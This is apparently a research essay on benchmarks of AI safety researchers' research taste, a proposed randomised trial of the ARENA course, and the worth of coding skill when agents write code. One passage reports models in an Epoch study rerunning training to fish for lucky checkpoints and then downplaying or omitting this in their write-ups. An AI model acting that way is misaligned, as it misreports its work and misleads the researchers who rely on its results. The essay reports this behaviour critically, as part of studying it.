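*q* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

| Preferences | Agreement | Implied accuracy of each rater |
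|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| The final 92 pairs | 77% | 87% |

Near 50%, a small change in agreement makes a large difference to the implied accuracy. The 53% comes from 328 comparisons, so its standard error is about three points even if the comparisons were independent. The data are therefore consistent with both 50% agreement, which would mean the raters were guessing, and 56%, which would mean each was right about two-thirds of the time.

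The answers and the checkers probably weren't equally accurate either, because the answers came from researchers who felt sure, while the checkers could have any level of confidence. If the answers were right 95% of the time and the checkers 80%, they would also agree 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77).

The 77% is how often experienced researchers agreed with the test's answer key, which may contain mistakes. Baig and colleagues call it an estimate of the researchers' accuracy, but if the key is right 87% of the time, somebody with perfect taste would score only 87%.

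Ties also affect the figure. Baig and colleagues left out comparisons in which the checkers gave both proposals the same score. This removed seven of the 92 pairs completely, so the 77% covers 85. Counting those seven as half-agreements would lower it to about 75%, and counting them as disagreements would lower it to about 72%. The formula doesn't account for ties, though a tie may mean that the two proposals are about equally good.

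Other choices matter as much. Baig and colleagues often compared scores from different people because no single checker had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one person had scored both. It was about 70% on the 52 pairs without any of the four most common proposals. One researcher also supplied the answers to 38 of the 92 pairs, so a high score partly means agreeing with that person.

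The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Suppose a fashionable technique leads every rater to choose the worse proposal in 30% of pairs, and that each rater is independently right 80% of the time in the rest. They always agree about the fashionable technique and agree on 68% of the other pairs, so their overall agreement is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.68 = 78%.

But each of them is right only 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of the time. The checkers in TASTE didn't take part in the discussion, so one persuasive partner couldn't produce agreement like this, though a belief common among people at MATS and Constellation could.

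### How AI models score on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest released in July 2026. Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. If the researchers' preferences are right 87% of the time, Fable 5 chose the better proposal in about 64% of pairs. The other models scored between 41% and 59%, and with only 92 pairs, none of them did clearly better than guessing.

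Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, but only 31% on pairs that answered the same question when it could see that question. The researchers and the models were both told not to worry about how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often chose the proposal that answered it more directly. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

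A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models couldn't. One of the test's designers agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. By comparison, Perez sends his two-page plans to several people who know the subject before he commits to a project.

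Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important for safety, more tractable and newer. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models considered newer (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and less tractable (−0.29 to −0.42). Their preferences had little to do with the models' ratings of importance (0.07 to 0.23), but the models may be bad at judging importance. The scoring instructions also told researchers that a proposal needn't fit the four months exactly, which may partly explain why they didn't favour easy projects. Because the researchers gave each proposal one overall score, nobody can tell how much of it reflected importance.

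### Tests with results to check against

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, judged methods by results instead of opinions. They collected pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and counted the one that won on more of the paper's benchmarks as better. They then recruited 25 language-processing researchers, five for each of five topics including alignment, to predict the winners of 45 difficult pairs.

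The majority vote of the five researchers was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Choosing the most accurate researcher for each topic after seeing the results raised this to 60.0%, but that figure is inflated because luck partly determines who scores highest. An AI system that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a paper search got 64.4%. It scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. Leading models of the time did no better than chance without this training.

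Individual researchers in this study matched their group's majority answer 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right less than half the time. Some of this agreement is automatic because each person's vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time. The rest could come from a shared bias, and Wen and colleagues found that people often fell for mathematically complicated ideas that didn't work. With only 45 pairs, the researchers' true accuracy could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower than measured.

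*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) made similar comparisons using public leaderboards. A small model trained in the study predicted the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. In both studies, somebody else had already set the research goal, so predicting the winner mainly tests tactical taste, and a method can win on every benchmark without making AI any safer.

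*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* gave models only the main finding from each of four safety papers and up to 64 attempts to propose the missing experiments. An AI judge decided which proposals matched. GPT-5.5 did best, recovering an average of about 21 of the 36 hidden findings, compared with about 16 for Fable 5. But the results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden findings from one paper but only two of seven from another. The study reports no human scores.

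This is also a test of tactical taste, since the problem and the first result are given. It scores models against the published paper, so a model gets no credit for a good experiment that the paper's researchers didn't think of. The five findings that every model missed were about a particular training technique, and the authors thought some of the models' alternatives were good ideas. A commenter who was building a similar test worried that this one used too few papers, and found an error in the check for whether models already knew the papers.

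Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test of how well models choose the next step in real research. Anthropic staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer in 51% of cases for the best model available in November 2025, and in 64% for the best model available in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, these figures can't show that models have better judgement than researchers.

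### Separating taste from coding

The tests above ask people or models to comment on research without doing it. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the person or model being tested directed a series of experiments while a separate coding agent did all the programming, so programming skill gave little advantage. They described an experiment, read the agent's report and decided what to try next, with up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor.

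Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach a given score. If the best human expert needed 20 hours and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight machine-learning tasks, and compared every model with the best expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. However, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, which Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely did.

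This is the cleanest available measure of tactical taste, and it separates taste from coding, as a study of ARENA would need to. But Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they don't measure whether somebody can pick a problem worth solving. Their tasks also come with a reliable score to improve, which alignment researchers usually don't have. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop.

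In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) left more of the choice to the models. Six models read recent papers on language processing, and each proposed five small experiments at a time, predicted their results and ranked them by how worthwhile they would be to run. Kanke then had coding agents attempt all 415, including the low-ranked ones, whose results would remain unknown in everyday research. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would, but there was no evidence that they were better than the first experiment each model wrote down. Kanke didn't test people, and the auditors' ratings of value are still opinions.

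Another team tried to measure strategic taste by how fast papers gain citations. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes TastyBench, in which models ranked 38 reinforcement learning papers from short summaries of their ideas. The models could hardly predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The team had no human scores for comparison and considered citation speed a flawed measure. It would be especially misleading for alignment, because a paper that starts a fad gains citations quickly whether or not the fad leads to useful work.

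| Test | Where the right answer comes from | Human result | Best AI result | Kind of taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Experienced researchers' preferences | 77% | 60% | Strategic, mixed with judgement of methods |
| Wen and colleagues | Benchmark results | 48.9% by majority vote | 64.4% on the same pairs | Tactical |
| Mule and colleagues | Benchmark results | None reported | 77.1% | Tactical |
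| *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* | Experiments in published papers | None reported | About 21 of 36 findings | Tactical |
| Anthropic | An AI judge with hindsight | Used as the comparison | Preferred to the human choice in 64% of cases | Tactical |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Scores on data kept back for testing | 1, by definition | 2.3 | Tactical |
| Kanke | Completed experiments and AI auditors | None reported | No clear benefit from ranking | Mostly tactical |
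| *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* | Speed of citation | None reported | Little success | Meant to be strategic, but closer to popularity |

None of these tests measures importance for safety. Those with objective answers measure whether something worked, which is closer to *p*, the chance of progress, than to *V*, its value. TASTE comes closest to measuring *V*, but it relies only on the opinions of ten people.

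### A trial of a course

Even so, organisers could learn more from these tests than from the self-ratings ARENA collects now. For a course with 29 places, the size of ARENA's seventh cohort, staff could choose 58 applicants they consider about equally good and draw lots for the places. ARENA gets hundreds of applications for each cohort, so finding 58 shouldn't be difficult. If staff want to admit a few outstanding people without a lottery, they can leave those people out of the comparison and run the trial over more cohorts.

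If the organisers assign places by lottery, neither ability nor motivation determines which applicants attend. The organisers should pay the applicants who miss out to take the tests, because otherwise the most enthusiastic would be the most likely to take them. They could also offer these applicants places a year or two later, but any comparison between the groups would have to end at that point.

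Everyone would judge 46 of the TASTE pairs before the course and the other 46 afterwards. Half of each group would start with one set and half with the other, in case one is easier. Nobody should see the answers between the tests. The same proposal shouldn't appear in both sets, which might mean dropping some pairs. At five minutes a pair, each test would take nearly four hours.

If people choose the preferred proposal about 60% of the time, the standard error of one person's score, from the luck of individual answers alone, is

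√(0.6 × 0.4 / 46) = 7.2 percentage points.

The gain is the difference between two such scores, so its standard error is √2 × 7.2, or 10.2 points. That is far too large to judge whether any one participant has improved. For the average gain of 29 people it falls to

10.2 / √29 = 1.9 points,

and for the difference between their gain and that of an equally large control group it is √2 × 1.9, or 2.7 points.

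With a standard error of 2.7 points, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in scores of about 7.5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Mistakes in the answer key make improvements harder to detect, because if the key is right 87% of the time, a ten-point improvement in real accuracy would raise scores by only about seven points. One cohort could therefore reveal a large effect but easily miss a modest one. Three cohorts, as many as ARENA scheduled for 2026, would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points and the detectable difference to a little over four.

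These figures account only for the noise in people's answers. Some participants will improve more than others, which adds uncertainty. Everyone also judges the same 92 pairs, so an improvement might not carry over to other proposals, and adding participants wouldn't fix that.

A gain on TASTE would also be ambiguous, because ARENA's participants spend five weeks in an office with safety researchers and could learn which ideas those researchers like without learning which are good. The organisers should therefore add a test with objective answers. Following Kanke's method, they could give everyone the same recent safety paper and a list of possible follow-up experiments, ask them to predict the results and choose which to run, and have a coding agent run every experiment on the list. This would measure tactical taste, which a five-week course has a better chance of improving. Full TasteVal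 runs would be too expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts cost an average of $9,123 each, including their pay, so one run for each of 58 people would cost about $529,000.

### Rating the projects people choose

A year later, the organisers would ask everyone in both groups for two short descriptions. The first would describe their current project and say who chose it. The second would describe the project they would most like to spend the next year on if they had funding and no need to satisfy a mentor. Without the second description, the trial might mostly measure the taste of mentors. ARENA's name could help graduates join better research groups, which would give them better projects even if the course hadn't changed their judgement. People who had left AI safety should still describe a project they would choose, because otherwise a course could seem successful just by discouraging its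 weakest participants from staying in the field.

Experienced researchers would rate the descriptions without knowing who wrote them, who had taken the course or what results the projects had produced. They should score importance and feasibility separately, so that a rise in one couldn't hide a fall in the other. They should also rate only projects on subjects they know well, which Baig and colleagues recommend after their raters often disagreed about whether techniques would work. Discussing the projects in pairs and recording their confidence might also help.

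The result could depend on who the judges are. Wentworth might rate projects that Nanda would recommend as unimportant. Averaging their scores would hide this disagreement, so the organisers should report each school's ratings separately. If graduates' projects improved according to interpretability researchers but not theorists, the course might have taught them one school's taste.

This design would still leave out much of what researchers mean by taste. TASTE measures how well people recognise a good proposal, but someone who does this well might still be unable to think of one. Its proposals grew out of projects on AI control, scalable oversight and model organisms, so it would probably miss any improvement in judgement about interpretability, the part of the course that ARENA's seventh cohort liked best. The proposals are also all for empirical projects of about four months. Someone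 who shares Wentworth's view of the field might consider both proposals in nearly every pair streetlighting, and the test doesn't let them answer "neither".

The ratings after a year would cover a wider choice of problems, but the judges would still be guessing how important those problems were. The organisers could keep the descriptions and have new judges rate them after five or ten years, when researchers would know more about how advanced AI systems go wrong. By then the course would have changed many times, so the new ratings would come too late to help the organisers improve it.

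## What is engineering fluency worth now that AI writes much of the code?

Many researchers now work much like the participants in TasteVal, who described an experiment, let an agent write and run the code, and read its report. ARENA's surveys suggest that the course mainly builds engineering fluency, much of which agents now supply cheaply. So even if the notebooks teach people to code very well, critics can object that participants spend five weeks learning to do work they could pay an agent to do.

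The commenter sturb made this objection in the discussion of *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*. They thought ARENA mainly helped with writing code, "the part most exposed to being addressed by agentic coding". In their view, a researcher can fairly safely leave most of the notebooks' fine detail to an agent, and if a project later requires one week's material, she can probably learn the core of it in about a week.

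### What agents can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

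*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. The trend is more certain than the exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

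An ARENA notebook takes participants about a day and comes with tests, so it is the kind of task agents do best. Everyday research is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task length based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. According to Faisal, the internal figures were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

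Some of this gap may come from employees giving agents vague or impossible tasks. If so, a researcher who can break a vague request into small steps with checkable answers should get much more from an agent.

### Good engineering and poor research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from unpublished research. One, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables have changed in character. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI credits and a separate GPU budget. The original researchers then reviewed its paper as they would a NeurIPS submission.

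The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. One agent spent just over a third of its credits and the other 41%, or roughly $1,000 to $1,250 per project.

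The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but the agents gave up on them after small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other agent's paper, called its reasoning "proof by example" because the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would.

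AI reviewers of the drafts found many of the faults that the researchers later raised, though they listed them among minor complaints, so poor criticism wasn't the main problem. The agents ran some of the experiments the reviewers asked for, but they mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have reconsidered the design.

People had supplied the questions, so these were failures of tactical taste. The study covered only two projects, and the reviewers had their own preferred methods and knew that AI had written the papers. Most new ARENA graduates would probably also fall short of a top conference's standard. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

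Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to each invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% ignoring how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

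When they got stuck, both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better results by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which could easily look like a discovery. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

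Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training, but they still couldn't match it. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several negative results. Owen and Bye concluded that carrying out ideas, not just having them, remains a bottleneck. The agents in the Kirgis study may have managed the engineering partly because they chose fairly simple experiments.

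METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the models' weak scores on TASTE. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts in TasteVal, but in that test it had a reliable score to improve.

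### How quickly the gap might close

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. Seven weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

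Models are also improving at tasks that require judgement. A year ago METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", but it now rates those of the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on a set of Epoch's regular tasks, which include planning research projects. When one Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task, though the two tests aren't directly comparable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that extended known results in several fields without any ideas from people, though nobody yet knows how many of those results will survive expert review.

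AI's research judgement may not improve as quickly as its coding has. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically check answers and reward correct ones. Good choices of research direction are much harder to reward because feedback takes so long.

AI has sped up research despite its weak judgement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Agents that are poor at choosing experiments can still be very useful if experienced researchers make those choices.

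### The argument for finding questions

AFFINE's organisers expect models to keep improving fastest on well-specified problems with a clear way to check the answer, but doubt that AI will handle alignment questions well when nobody has yet framed them properly. They also warn that people struggle to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't do themselves. They conclude that progress will depend on people who understand the alignment problem well enough to find the right questions and state them clearly.

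If they are right, newcomers should spend more time on strategic taste and less on notebooks. The evidence only partly supports this, because the agents in the Kirgis and Epoch studies failed on clear questions that people had given them. For now, somebody also has to judge whether an experiment answers the question, and whether a negative result means the idea is bad or only that the test was too small.

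AFFINE's warning about evaluating unfamiliar work is also a good argument for learning to code. The organisers were thinking mainly of theory, but someone who has never written an activation-patching experiment will find it hard to tell whether an agent has written one correctly.

### What a fluent researcher can still catch

Agents are good at fixing bugs that crash a program, because they can easily tell when it runs again. Bugs that let the program run and produce a plausible plot are more dangerous. So are confounds, which are differences other than the researcher's proposed cause that could explain a result.

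The researchers who traced the GPT-2 small circuit nearly missed a confound in their first comparison sentences, which still contained a repeated name. An agent could now write the code for that comparison in minutes, but the code would run just as well with the wrong sentences. In the personas project, the agent used a fixed list of words to measure how wordy a model was. The project's AI reviewer flagged that the list might measure the topic of conversation instead. A person may no longer have to find every problem like this, but still has to decide which ones ruin the experiment.

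These skills also affect how much a researcher can learn from experiments that take little of her time. Suppose each experiment takes her four hours of coding and debugging and two hours of planning and interpretation, so she can do 20 in a month of 120 working hours. Now suppose an agent takes over the coding, but 20% of its experiments have a hidden fault that changes the conclusion. The table compares three researchers who use the agent.

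| Researcher | Time spent checking | Faults caught | Experiments in a month | Wrong results she believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 30 minutes | 80% | 48 | About 2 |
| Less fluent | 2 hours | 25% | 30 | 4 or 5 |
| Doesn't check | None | None | 60 | 12 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why fluency could remain valuable even if a researcher never writes code herself. The fluent researcher does more than twice as many experiments as before, and only about 4% of her results mislead her. The researcher who doesn't check does more experiments still, but 20% of her results are wrong. If she develops her taste from those results, she will learn to trust some bad ideas and reject some good ones.

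Some parts of fluency, such as remembering a library's commands, setting up machines and typing out standard algorithms like DQN, will probably lose most of their value. Knowing how to read results should stay valuable longer. A reader of Fable 5's write-up needs to ask how many runs it did, which one it reported, and whether the older method had as many attempts.

Knowing what an experiment costs is useful too. Both agents in the Kirgis study stopped with more than half their credits unspent, even though their own reviewers considered the papers too weak. A good research engineer might have used that money to test the abandoned hypotheses on better data.

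Agarwal thinks people also need taste in software, especially now that AI writes so much code, and proposed the week of open-source work partly to develop it. One of the Kirgis agents, for example, left its working code in a sprawling set of folders. Untidy code matters less in a throwaway experiment, but it makes mistakes harder to find if someone builds on the work.

### Learning with an AI assistant

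In his guide for newcomers to interpretability, Nanda tells them to use language models extensively, but also to write code and re-implement key results by hand. He wants learners to understand the core techniques well enough to code them on a model like GPT-2 small. He recommends using AI because by September 2025 he thought models were already better at interpretability than a beginner, though they struggled to beat experts.

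He mostly recommends AI as a tutor. A learner can explain activation patching in her own words, ask the model what she missed, and revise her explanation until it is right. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation. She can check doubtful answers with another model. She can also ask for coding exercises with blank functions and tests, like ARENA's.

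AI also reduces the advantage of a course because, if a model can write exercises and explain mistakes, people can learn much of the same material at home. Agarwal expected teaching assistants to add less as models got better at explaining. ARENA would still provide structure, motivation and company, which some participants valued more than the teaching.

AI also makes it easier to finish a notebook without learning much. A participant who can't write the logit-difference function can ask an agent for it and pass the test within seconds. The test shows that the code is correct, but not whether she understands why it subtracts one logit from another. She might leave more confident than someone who spent an hour struggling to write it.

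A course could test what people learn from writing code by having half of its pairs write a notebook's code themselves and the other half direct an agent to write it. The following week, everyone would look for a hidden fault in a new experiment without AI. If both groups did equally well, the course could safely leave more of the coding to agents. If the first group did better, that would suggest writing the code had taught them something about finding faults that directing an agent had not.

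### How courses are responding

ARENA's main changes in 2026 were new topics. In some of its exercises, participants build agents or use them to study other models, which gives them useful experience of how agents fail. But the new topics don't settle how much code participants should write themselves.

AFFINE responded by avoiding all empirical work and teaching people to look for questions. That may suit someone who already codes well or wants to do theory, but it gives a future experimenter no practice at checking a coding agent's work. Agarwal's research sprints would keep the experiments but have participants run them with coding agents.

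A course could combine this with Nanda's advice. Participants might write a transformer and one patching experiment by hand, then let agents write most of the later code. One notebook could contain an agent's finished analysis, with working code and the faulty comparison sentences from the GPT-2 small study. The learner would decide whether to believe the conclusion. If agents also saved her a few days of routine coding, she could spend them on her own question and still have time to drop it for a better one.
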